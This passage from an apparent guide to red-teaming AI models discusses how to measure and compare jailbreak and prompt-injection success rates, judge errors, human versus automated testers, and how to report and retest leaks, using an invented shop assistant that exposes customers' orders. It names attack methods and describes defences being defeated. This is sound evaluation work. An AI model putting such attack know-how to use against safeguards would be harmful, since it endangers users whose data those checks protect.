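The assistant could pass all of these tests by refusing to talk about parcels. Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, scores the request and the reply separately, partly to catch this. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains that the company's graders score the request before they read the reply. Otherwise, a dangerous reply would make an innocent request look malicious, and a harmless reply would make a malicious request look innocent.

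The graders then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who receives working code only has to choose a target, but one who receives an explanation must still write the code. Graders score the conversation as a whole because three partial answers can add up to a complete tool. The two scores together set the severity of a finding. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

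Defenders and attackers both use port scanners to find open ports on a network, and most people who ask about these tools are developers, students or defenders. Scale Labs' *Defensive Refusal Bias* used 2,390 real examples from a college cyber defence competition and found that models refuse legitimate defensive requests that share wording with attacks.

The opposite error comes from cover stories. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two requests for the same actions with different introductions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Scale AI's graders ignore the cover story and score what the user asks for.

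Scale AI also writes four prompts of increasing risk on one topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The shop could have A ask about A's own parcel, about delivery times to B's street, about a parcel that A claims to be collecting for B, and about B's order by name. The assistant should answer the first two and refuse the last. The shop has to decide how the assistant should respond to the third before anyone can score it.

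The harmless versions don't help a planner reach its goal of leaking B's order, so the testers have to add them to the run.

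## Turning judgments into success rates

Once every probe has a verdict, the testers can calculate an attack success rate. The shop doesn't need this rate to decide whether to launch. It does need it to compare options, such as two models it might buy or two planners it might use, though comparing success rates is harder than it looks.

### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats a success rate as an estimate, much as survival in a medical trial estimates survival among future patients. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of those on the old drug are alive after three. The first rate is higher, but we can't tell which drug is better because the rates cover different periods.

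To say what a success rate estimates, testers have to specify four things:

- The success criteria. At the shop, a reply succeeds if it contains a true fact about B's order that A didn't supply.
- The distribution of goals, meaning which unwanted behaviours the test covers and in what proportions. If 30 goals concern delivery dates and one concerns a home address, the rate is mostly about delivery dates.
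- The conditions, such as what the attackers know, what they can change and whether they can practise on the target.
- The aggregation, which is how the verdicts on single replies combine into one result per goal.

Comparing two success rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures its own quantity accurately. Collecting more data can't fix a comparison that lacks either one.

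A comparison of success rates is not coherent if the goals or conditions differ. A model may seem weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the requests for adult content were easier. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the effect of conditions. The strongest existing attack hijacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. An attack that red teamers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

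### Four rates from the same verdicts

Suppose the shop's testers add three more customers' orders as goals and try each of five methods once on each order. The results are invented.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 | Method 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Leak | Leak | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| Order 2 | Leak | No | No | No | No |
| Order 3 | No | Leak | No | No | No |
| Order 4 | No | No | No | No | No |

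Seven of the 20 attempts succeeded (35%). Three of the four orders leaked at least once (75%). The best single method leaked two orders (50%). Only one order leaked on every attempt (25%).

Researchers have published all of these as attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for the 75% rate and another used it for the 50% rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strictest version, counting a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. That rate falls as testers add attempts, while the 75% rate rises.

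The best-method rate can also mislead whoever has to fix the system. If the shop blocked only method 1, order 3 would still leak through method 2. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same problem with variants of PAIR, where the best variant failed on requests that other variants could get through. It recommends reporting the spread across variants as well as the best result.

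### How repetition raises the rate

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a probability p of 0.01 of succeeding on each attempt, 392 attempts produce at least one success about 98% of the time, even though the attack itself has not improved.

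In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their method, Generation Exploitation, on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Their method generated 392 replies to each request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG spent 500 steps refining a prompt and then got a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have let GCG try 392 of the prompts it produced along the way. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from the published success rates.

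The formula applies to one goal at a time, because goals differ in difficulty. Suppose every goal in one set has a 10% chance of success per attempt. In another set, attempts always succeed on one goal in ten and never on the others. Both sets average 10% on a single attempt. After 20 attempts per goal, the average chance of at least one success is 88% in the first set and still 10% in the second.

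In CAISI's tests, the average success rate across five hijacking tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% success rate per attempt, 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have produced at least one success on each, so at least one task must have been much harder than the average suggests. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because the consequences differ: one task sends a harmless email, while another steals the user's files and deletes the originals.

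If the attempts are independent, putting the average chance into the formula gives an upper limit, because differences between goals can only lower the result. OpenAI reports two figures for GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% per attempt on one test and 8.5% for at least one success in 15 attempts on another. At an average of 0.21% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be at most 3.1%. Repetition therefore explains less than half of the 8.5%, and the rest must come from differences between the tests.

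Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the differences between goals to predict what a larger budget would achieve. They make n attempts at each goal and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the goals' chances of success. Their prediction for N attempts is

ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

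The exponent α comes from the fitted curve. A small α means that many goals almost never succeed, so extra attempts raise the success rate slowly. If 60% of goals have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted rate after 1,000 attempts is 84%. In the paper's experiments, predictions from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

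The ranking of methods can also change with the number of attempts allowed. Feng and colleagues found that, on GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes a prompt's text started behind another method, ADV-LLM, but was ahead by the fifteenth attempt.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many replies each could use. On the small model Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies per request, while DeepInception, which hides the request in a story, succeeded on 32% with one. When both attacks were allowed five replies per request, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Some of the fall may have come from cutting rewriting's parallel searches from five to one, which gave it fewer starting points.

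With enough attempts, a success rate that counts a system as compromised after one successful attack no longer distinguishes between systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Every model failed at least once, although some failed far more often than others.

### Asking plainly, many times

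If repetition alone raises the success rate, the natural baseline for an attack is the plain request, sent as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B, with the randomness of its replies set very high (a temperature of 2.0). For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies succeeded.

The requests came from a study in which Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts per request. As a baseline, they asked each plain question once, which succeeded 31% of the time. Their best method reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable. Even so, a method that needs 50 attempts to reach 60% may be doing worse than repeating the plain question.

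Many of the requests were barely harmful, which explains some of the 83%. A high success rate on such requests is a poor measure of safety. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and concluded that answering would be a clear violation for one, borderline for seven and plainly acceptable for two.

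Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 more clearly harmful requests 100 times each on Llama 2 7B, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. None succeeded with one reply per request. With 100 replies, the success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model with a rubric. One author read the replies and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. Repetition did make the model fail, but two of the three automated judges gave rates that were far too high.

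Every extra reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. Over 50 harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. A judge that seems accurate on single replies could therefore produce a success rate of nearly 40% for a model that never gives a harmful reply.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

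Judge errors also matter when each goal gets only one attempt. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Adding the two kinds of counted reply gives the rate that testers should expect to measure:

E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

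Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems. For each system, attacks truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate. The counts below are calculated from their figures.

| Per 100 replies | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
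| Replies the judge gets right | 80 | 80 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that its overall accuracy is the same on each. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The same can happen when comparing attacks. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce more confused replies, which judges sometimes count as successes.

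If the testers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. To get the error rates, people have to label a sample of replies from each target and each attack separately.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the shop's assistant leaks in 3 of 3,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, the testers will see about 33 apparent leaks, of which 30 are false.

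### The 85% success rate on Llama Scout

Dheekonda and colleagues got their 85% success rate against Llama Scout in a test with 68 goals that took about three hours. Dreadnode's agent ran 674 attacks, each applying one method to one goal, made up of 7,727 trials, or individual attempts.

The paper sorts the attacks by outcome and also by severity, using a score from 0 to 1:

| Outcome | Attacks | Severity | Findings |
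|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 401 (59.5%) | Critical, 0.9 or more | 232 |
| Partial | 20 (3.0%) | High, 0.7 or more | 141 |
| Refusal | 253 (37.5%) | Medium, 0.5 or more | 48 |
| | | Low, 0.3 or more | 152 |
| Total | 674 | Total | 573 |

The headline rate doesn't match the outcomes. Of the 674 attacks, 59.5% were jailbreaks, and 421 (62.5%) were either jailbreaks or partial successes. But there are 573 findings, equal to 85.0% of the attacks. The difference between 573 and 421 is 152, which is exactly the number of findings rated Low.

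Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* documentation suggests an explanation. It defines the success rate as findings rated Low or higher divided by total attacks, and describes Low as "minimal compliance". If the study used this formula, it counted 152 attacks as refusals among the outcomes but as successes in the headline success rate. The paper doesn't state its formula, so this is an inference, but the numbers fit exactly.

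A low cutoff can be reasonable if the reader knows about it. The testing tool Strands Agents also counts scores of 0.3 or more as successes by default, but its documentation warns that the resulting rate includes partial engagement and suggests 0.7 for counting only substantial failures. According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, the tool also excludes attacks that ended in an error, which reduces the denominator. If 45 of 1,000 attacks succeed and 100 end in errors, the success rate is 4.5% with the errors included and 5.0% without them.

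The success rates for the three attack methods in the Llama Scout study are also inconsistent with the headline rate of 85%. TAP scored 96%. Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, and Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP), a relative of TAP, both scored 100%. An overall rate can't be lower than all the rates it combines, so the method rates and the headline rate can't describe the same 674 attacks under the same definition of success.

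The percentages may come from a much smaller set of trials. The charts in Dreadnode's *Analytics & Reporting* give the same three percentages, along with 254 trials for TAP, 94 for Crescendo and 86 for GAP, and an example of ten goals per method. Dheekonda and colleagues report averages of 25.4, 9.4 and 8.6 trials per goal, which are those totals divided by ten. The percentages may therefore cover only 434 of the 7,727 trials, though this too is an inference. Even then, successes can't be counted per goal, because no whole number of successes out of ten makes 96%. They might be counted per combination of a goal and one transform.

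Dreadnode's *Assessments* defines the success rate differently, as the share of trials that achieved the goal. For Llama Scout, that would be at least 401 of 7,727 trials, or 5.2%, since each jailbreak needs at least one successful trial. The study doesn't report how many trials succeeded or how many of the 68 goals the agent achieved at least once. A buyer would probably assume the 85% refers to goals achieved.

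In a small example from Dreadnode's *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign*, the success rate varies widely depending on whether it is calculated by variant, goal or trial. The agent tried one goal in five variants, four of which succeeded, and reported 80%. The rate by goal would be 100%. The four successful variants took five trials in total and the failed one took 70, so the rate by trial would be about 5% if each successful variant stopped at its first success. One of the four was the plain request, which succeeded on its first trial, so no attack was needed to achieve the goal.

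The Llama Scout study has no comparable baseline. Its attacks averaged 11.5 trials each, so a fair baseline would send each plain request 11 or 12 times. The paper gives an 80% rate for attacks without a transform, but the attack method still rewrote the requests in those attacks. One model, Kimi K2, served as both attacker and judge, so any errors it made in judging could also have steered the attacks. The study is still good evidence that Llama Scout fails often, because there were 401 jailbreaks even by the strictest count, but its 85% success rate isn't comparable with another tool's.

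### What to state with a rate

A rate also needs an interval to show how much it could vary by chance. For n goals and a measured rate r, a rough 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Nguyen and colleagues' 50% success rate on 50 requests has a confidence interval of about 36% to 64%. Using their 5,000 replies as the sample size would wrongly narrow it to 49% to 51%, because asking the same question 100 times doesn't show how the model would handle a new one. Even the wider interval doesn't account for the judge's errors or variation between complete runs.

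When nothing succeeds, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width, and the upper limit is instead about 3/n. If the shop's testers replay one probe 3,000 times, with a reset each time, and see no leak, they can be 95% confident that it works less than 0.1% of the time. They can't draw this conclusion if a planner sent 3,000 different probes.

Suppose the parties now sign a second scope page with 30 invented orders as goals, and divide the 3,000 calls equally between the planner and a plain question. The testers could report the result like this:

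| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Orders with at least one confirmed leak, out of 30 |
| Budget | Up to 50 calls per order |
| Retries | 40 calls timed out; the harness repeated them and counted both calls towards the budget |
| Judge | A search for the invented facts; a person read every match and 200 of the other replies |
| Target version | Staging build 4.2, with the same configuration throughout |
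| Rate and interval | 15 of 30 (50%), with a 95% interval of 32% to 68% |
| Simple baseline | The plain question, up to 50 times per order: 12 of 30 (40%) |

The planner exposed three more orders than the plain question did, which is too few to show it is better at finding leaks. The interval is also calculated as if the 30 orders were independent tests. If all the leaks came through the same faulty lookup tool, the shop has found only one fault, and the 50% rate is of very little use for predicting how the assistant would do after a repair.

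## How planners compare with human testers and fixed prompts

The shop's planner exposed 15 orders and the plain question exposed 12, but a success rate is only one thing that a planner might improve. The shop could instead pay a skilled person to spend two days on the assistant, or rerun its list of 200 prompts. Which of these is best depends on what the shop wants to improve:

| What a planner might improve | How the shop could measure it |
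|---|---|
| Speed | Hours from signing the scope to the first leak that a person has confirmed |
| Cost | Model calls plus wages, including time spent on false alarms |
| Success on known goals | Share of the 30 test orders exposed within a fixed number of calls |
| Discovery | Number of separate faults that nobody had thought to look for |
| Judgment | Whether the people who run the shop agree that the reported leaks are the ones that matter |

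Published comparisons mostly measure speed and success on known goals, which are the easiest to count.

### People with scripts and people without

The largest comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges from Crucible, a free site where Dreadnode hosts AI security puzzles. All the challenges had language models as targets. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

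These rates count pairs of one person and one challenge, so someone who failed 600 times and then succeeded counts as a success. Only 2% of individual attempts worked. "Automated" means the person used a script in at least one session, whether or not an AI planner was involved.

The site didn't record who used a script, so the researchers inferred it. They first applied simple rules, such as labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models then helped label the rest. Under these rules, someone who gave up after two attempts counts as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so some of the 22-point gap probably reflects persistence.

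People also chose their own methods and challenges. Those who write scripts may be more skilled or more determined, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But people who solve a challenge quickly by typing have no reason to write a script, so scripts get used where typing has already failed, which would hide some of the benefit. The choice of challenge can't explain the whole gap, because the automated rate was higher on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on several of them fewer than five people used a script. To measure the effect of automation, researchers would have to assign people to scripts or typing at random and give everyone the same challenges and time.

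Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones, but the same selection affects this comparison. In one session, a script revealed a hidden table on its 614th variation of a database request. In another, on a different puzzle, a person got the secret on the twelfth attempt by disguising the request as a game.

### AI agents on the same puzzles

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 70 Crucible challenges. The targets included language models and older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Each agent received the same starting notebook as a human participant, could write and run Python code, and had up to 100 steps. Nearly all the models attempted each challenge ten times.

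| Model | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 of 70 (61%) | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 of 70 (56%) | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 of 70 (49%) | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 of 70 (41%) | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 70 | 0% |

The scores are now historical, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and their successors are far more capable, but the comparison with people is still instructive. On the extractor2 challenge, 99 of 444 people succeeded and all 12 models failed. If each run had had a 22% chance of success, as people did, more than 100 failures in a row would have been practically impossible. On the turtle challenge, only 4 of 69 people succeeded, while three of the models each solved it in one of ten runs.

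Dawson and colleagues also report that the agents were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on hard challenges, but this greatly overstates the agents' advantage. The average human time for one challenge is 2,440 hours, which is more than three months of round-the-clock work. Mulla and colleagues, using data from the same site, counted all the time between a person's first attempt and their success, including breaks, and the human times in AIRTBench look like the same measure. The ratio therefore compares a model's working time with the total time that elapsed for a person.

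The agents' times also leave out failed runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 15,100 tokens in a successful run and 86,800 in a failed one. Since 53.1% of its runs failed, each success really cost

15,100 + (0.531 / 0.469) × 86,800 ≈ 113,000 tokens

or about 7.5 times the figure for a successful run. The agents were probably still much faster than people, but these figures can't show by how much.

Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a later comparison from conventional security, a December 2025 study with Stanford on a large organisation's live network. It reports that purpose-built agents can outperform most human professionals. If that carries over to AI targets, a planner may already be a better tester than the average professional, though it may still miss things that the best people find.

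### What a crowd finds that a search misses

The best evidence for human testers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used several automated methods, including a search in which a language model suggests changes to the most promising prompts, and held a contest with more than 500 participants.

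AgentDojo's standard attacks, which are fixed prompts, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a third defence, MetaSecAlign, the reported success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks was 2%, and the search raised that to 96%. Nasr and colleagues warn that a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to defeat once somebody designs a new attack. An organisation that tests only with a public prompt set could therefore badly overestimate its security.

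People did better still. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time, with a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it. The researchers didn't give the search equal effort, so the result doesn't show that one person beats one program. But the people often had only limited information about the target, whereas the search had access to the confidence scores of the detectors it had to evade. At the least, the contest proves that working attacks existed and the search didn't find them.

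The automated attacks still depended on experts, who chose a suitable method for each defence and tuned it. Those tasks are a large part of what a planner is supposed to do alone.

Gray Swan also runs public contests. Its first, in autumn 2024, had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. A later one drew 464 people and more than 272,000 attacks, or nearly 600 per person, far more than the shop could expect from a tester in two days. This appears to be the contest that CAISI analysed, in which every model failed. NIST, which includes CAISI, adds that more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

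A successful human attack can also be useful long after a contest. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that between 15% and 50% of the attacks in Gray Swan's arena also worked on other models. The Gray Swan benchmark in OpenAI's system card is a fixed prompt set that reuses attacks people found in such contests.

Gray Swan relaunched its arena on 20 October 2026 with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The top performer in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a gift for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because it often means setting up web pages or forum posts for the agent to read. The smaller pool of testers gives companies a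 reason to automate, and Gray Swan sells an automated tester, Shade, alongside the arena. The arena's rules require a person to drive each AI agent, so its results won't show what an unattended planner can do.

Microsoft's account of red teaming 100 products makes a different case for human testers, arguing that testing needs subject expertise, knowledge of other cultures and emotional intelligence, for instance to judge how a chatbot should answer somebody in distress. It reports experience without a control group, but it concerns judgment, which the contests hardly measure.

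The shop has a problem of this kind, because its planner looks for order numbers and addresses, as the scope specifies. A person might realise that the worst leak would be telling a customer's violent former partner the delivery day and street name. The planner can test for this leak thoroughly once somebody has thought of it, but nothing in the published comparisons suggests that it would have ranked the leak first unprompted.

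### How much depends on the harness

A planner that does worse than a human tester may have a weak model or a badly fitting harness. Lasso Security, an AI security company, tried to separate these causes by running five attacking models in two harnesses, the open-source framework deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The instructions, targets and tool stayed the same. Each of the ten combinations ran 20 missions five times, for a total of 1,000 attacks.

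Averaged over all five models, the harnesses performed almost identically, but TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) describes one large difference. Kimi K2.6 won 22 times with deepagents, averaging 14.3 turns per attack, but only once with the Claude SDK, averaging one turn. The SDK uses Anthropic's message format, and the software that translated it for Kimi cut the attacks short.

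The effect was smaller or took another form for other models. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well with both harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar totals with both, but got more system prompts with one and more harmful content with the other. A safety filter between the attacker and its model provider blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks with deepagents and none with the SDK on the same four missions, apparently because the harnesses format requests differently.

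The Kimi result is weak evidence that the harness generally matters as much as the model, because it mainly reflects a compatibility fault, and a competent team would notice attacks that end after one turn. Evidence from other kinds of task is mixed. *How good is your harness?* finds that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, choosing the best harness helps about as much as choosing the best model. *Does the Harness Matter?*, by Huang and Sun, finds that on Agents' Last Exam, changing the model moved scores by 18 points, while changing the harness moved them by 5 or 6.

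Any comparison of "AI" with people compares one particular setup with a particular group of people. Dawson and colleagues used a single harness in AIRTBench and don't claim it was the best, so their models might have scored higher with another. The shop should record the harness and its version along with the model, and read a few traces before concluding that a planner found nothing.

### Testing the "weeks to hours" claim

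Dheekonda and colleagues claim that their agent cuts weeks of work to hours. Their evidence is the Llama Scout test, which took about three hours from the operator's first instruction to a set of classified findings. They acknowledge that it was this quick partly because it used few methods and categories of harm, and say that a comprehensive assessment takes days in their own operations.

The three-hour figure is believable, but the "weeks" are harder to check because nobody ran and timed the same test the old way. The comparison also assumes that the operator writes the workflow by hand. A general coding agent could now write a PyRIT script, which might save much of the same time without a specialised planner. An operator who already has a working script also doesn't need weeks for the second test.

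The Llama Scout test produced 573 findings, which need human review because, according to the paper, automated judges can invent, exaggerate or misclassify them. At two minutes per finding, the review would take 19 hours, more than six times as long as the test. Reviewers could check a sample instead, but a person would still need to confirm any finding that the owner is going to act on.

Saving time matters little if the agent chooses poor tests, and Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare its choice of strategies with an expert's. A fair trial could randomly assign each of ten applications, with faults unknown to either side, to an expert with ordinary tools or an operator with the agent. Both sides would get the same number of calls and the same working hours, including review. People who didn't know which side had produced a finding would count the separate faults and rate their severity.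 Without such a trial, the evidence supports only the claim that the agent can set up and run a large batch of known attacks in an afternoon without anyone writing code.

### Where fixed prompts are better

Suppose the shop changes its filter and wants to know whether the assistant has become safer. A planner will send different probes to each version, so a lower success rate could mean a better filter or an unlucky search. A fixed set sends the same prompts to both versions, so only the target changes.

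The fixed set also allows a more sensitive comparison, because the shop can match the results prompt by prompt. For example, the shop might send each of its 200 prompts once to each version and find that ten leak an order only before the change and two leak only after it. The prompts that gave the same result both times don't help show which version is safer. If the versions were equally safe, each of the other 12 would be equally likely to leak only before or only after the change, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. The shop would therefore have reasonable evidence of an improvement from only 400 calls.

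Fixed prompts are better than planners for regression tests, which check whether an update has brought back an old failure. They are also better for tracking a system over months and for reproducing a result exactly. An engineer repairing a leak needs the message that caused it, and a planner asked to find the leak again may take a different route or miss it.

Fixed sets also cost less to run because they need no attacking model, and they are sometimes stronger. In the AutoRedTeamer experiments, one prompt written by a human expert beat two automated search methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

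Fixed prompts become less informative over time. After a year of repairs, the shop's assistant may pass all 200 because developers fixed those particular failures, or because the model's provider trained it on similar prompts. A perfect score then shows only that the known failures haven't returned. The assistant could still fail against adaptive attacks, given the gap Nasr and colleagues found between these and fixed attacks. The shop can keep the set private and add prompts for new leaks, but it still needs a planner or a person to find those leaks.

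### Mixed teams and the work of triage

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with the ideas and use scripts to try variations. In their data, people who used only scripts solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who mixed scripted and manual sessions solved 63.1%. This gap doesn't necessarily contradict the recommendation. Many people probably mixed methods because the first one had failed, so the lower figure may just reflect harder cases.

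At the shop, a tester might notice that the assistant is unusually helpful to anyone who says they are collecting a parcel for a neighbour. The planner can then try that claim overnight on all 30 test orders, through both chat and tickets. It reports 40 apparent leaks. The tester finds that 12 are false, 26 come from the same fault in the lookup tool and two come from a ticket route that nobody had considered.

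This sorting, called triage, becomes a larger part of people's work as planners do more of the probing. It can take a lot of work if the planner grades its own attacks. In Lasso's study, the attacking agents reported 303 successful attacks, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. TechTalks quotes one of the researchers, Michael Sromin, as saying that self-grading would have put the success rate at about 42% when it was 25%. Sromin recommends a separate judge and, wherever possible, a planted secret that software can match exactly, like the invented facts in customer B's order.

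Triage also takes skill. A reviewer has to see that 26 leaks share a cause, and that the two unfamiliar ones may deserve more attention than all the others. Somebody who has never attacked such a system would find this difficult, which is a good reason to keep testers in practice. If the shop hires a tester for two days and reviewing the planner's results takes both, the tester has no time left to try their own attacks. The shop would do better to reserve the first day for the tester's own ideas, before the planner's results can influence them.

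## Reporting findings and retesting after a fix

The planner's overnight run on the shop's assistant produced 28 real leaks with two causes: a lookup tool that doesn't check who is asking, and a route through support tickets. The engineer needs to know what to fix, so the tester has to turn the 28 transcripts into two findings, one for each cause. Each finding should specify what to change and how someone else can later check that the change worked.

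### From trace to closed finding

The tester first removes duplicates, then groups the leaks by the tool recorded in the log rather than by their wording. Twenty-six involve the lookup tool and two involve the ticket search. This grouping is provisional because different faults can leave similar traces. After the repair, the tester can replay all 26 lookup conversations, and any that still leak belong in a separate finding.

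The tester next reproduces the leak by cutting each conversation down to the shortest version that still leaks, resetting the staging copy and replaying it 20 times. Suppose the lookup conversation leaks 8 times and the ticket conversation once. The finding should include these counts, because an engineer who tries the ticket conversation once and sees a refusal may dismiss the report as a mistake.

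A person then confirms the leak, rates its severity and looks for the cause. For the first finding, the tester can call the lookup tool from customer A's account without the model. If the tool still returns customer B's order, rewriting the assistant's instructions won't fix the leak.

The owner shouldn't have to wait for the full report to start repairs. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends staging them as emergency, provisional and fundamental measures. The shop might switch off the lookup tool that afternoon, add an output filter the next day and build a proper permission check within a week. It would still need the permission check after adding the filter, because the filter would stop the visible leaks but the tool would keep returning orders without checking permissions properly.

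The retest begins by replaying the original conversation. If the lookup route's true leak rate was 40%, 20 clean replays would be very strong evidence of a change, because an unrepaired system would produce them in only about one in 27,000 sets of 20. The ticket route needs more replays. If its true leak rate was 5%, an unrepaired system would produce 20 clean replays 36% of the time, and the tester would need 59 clean replays to bring that probability below 5%.

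A filter that blocks only the exact message would pass this retest, so the tester also needs to try new wordings and let the planner attack the repaired version. The assistant should still answer A's questions about A's own parcel. Testers have good reason to check that a repair works. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, cites NewsGuard's 2023 finding that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard still produced as many false narratives five months after their developers had reportedly strengthened the safeguards.

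Before closing the finding, the shop saves a regression test. For the lookup tool, this can be an ordinary software test, run whenever the code changes, that requests B's order from A's account and passes only if the request is refused. For the ticket route, the shop has to replay the conversation repeatedly whenever the model, instructions, filters or search change.

### What evidence to keep

A screenshot of the assistant giving user B's address to user A doesn't prove a leak, because A might have typed the address two messages earlier. The reply might also come from an old build, or be the only leak in 500 tries. For reasons like these, *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* calls a screenshot weak evidence by itself.

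The essay recommends recording:

- the system, version, date, environment and settings
- the tester's access and the full interaction
- the expected behaviour, the observed behaviour and the policy that applies
- the attempts to reproduce the failure
- how someone judged the result, and why they chose the severity rating
- who is affected, and the known limitations.

Stating the expected behaviour in a finding prevents a common argument about whether the assistant failed. For example, if a shop never decided whether a neighbour may ask its assistant about a customer's parcel, an engineer can reply that the assistant did what it was built to do.

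Screenshots are still useful as illustrations. The Japanese guide recommends taking them when an attack succeeds, alongside complete logs. For manual tests, it suggests routing the traffic through a proxy that records every message.

Dreadnode's platform automatically creates a finding record from the trace. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, each record contains a severity level, a score from 0 to 1, the "best attacker prompt" with the target's reply, the attack method and transforms, category tags and a link to the full conversation. The link makes the record far better than a screenshot. But the list doesn't include the expected behaviour, the number of successful replays or the limits of the test. The best prompt shows that a failure is possible, but a reader would still have to find out how reliably the prompt works.

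### Dreadnode's severity rule

Dreadnode sorts attack goals into 15 categories, nine with a top severity of Critical and six with a top severity of High. Credential leaks and extraction of personal information are in the first group, while bias and general jailbreaks are in the second. The judge's score then determines the level:

| Score | Category that can reach Critical | Category that can reach High |
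|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Critical | High |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | High | Medium |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Medium | Medium |
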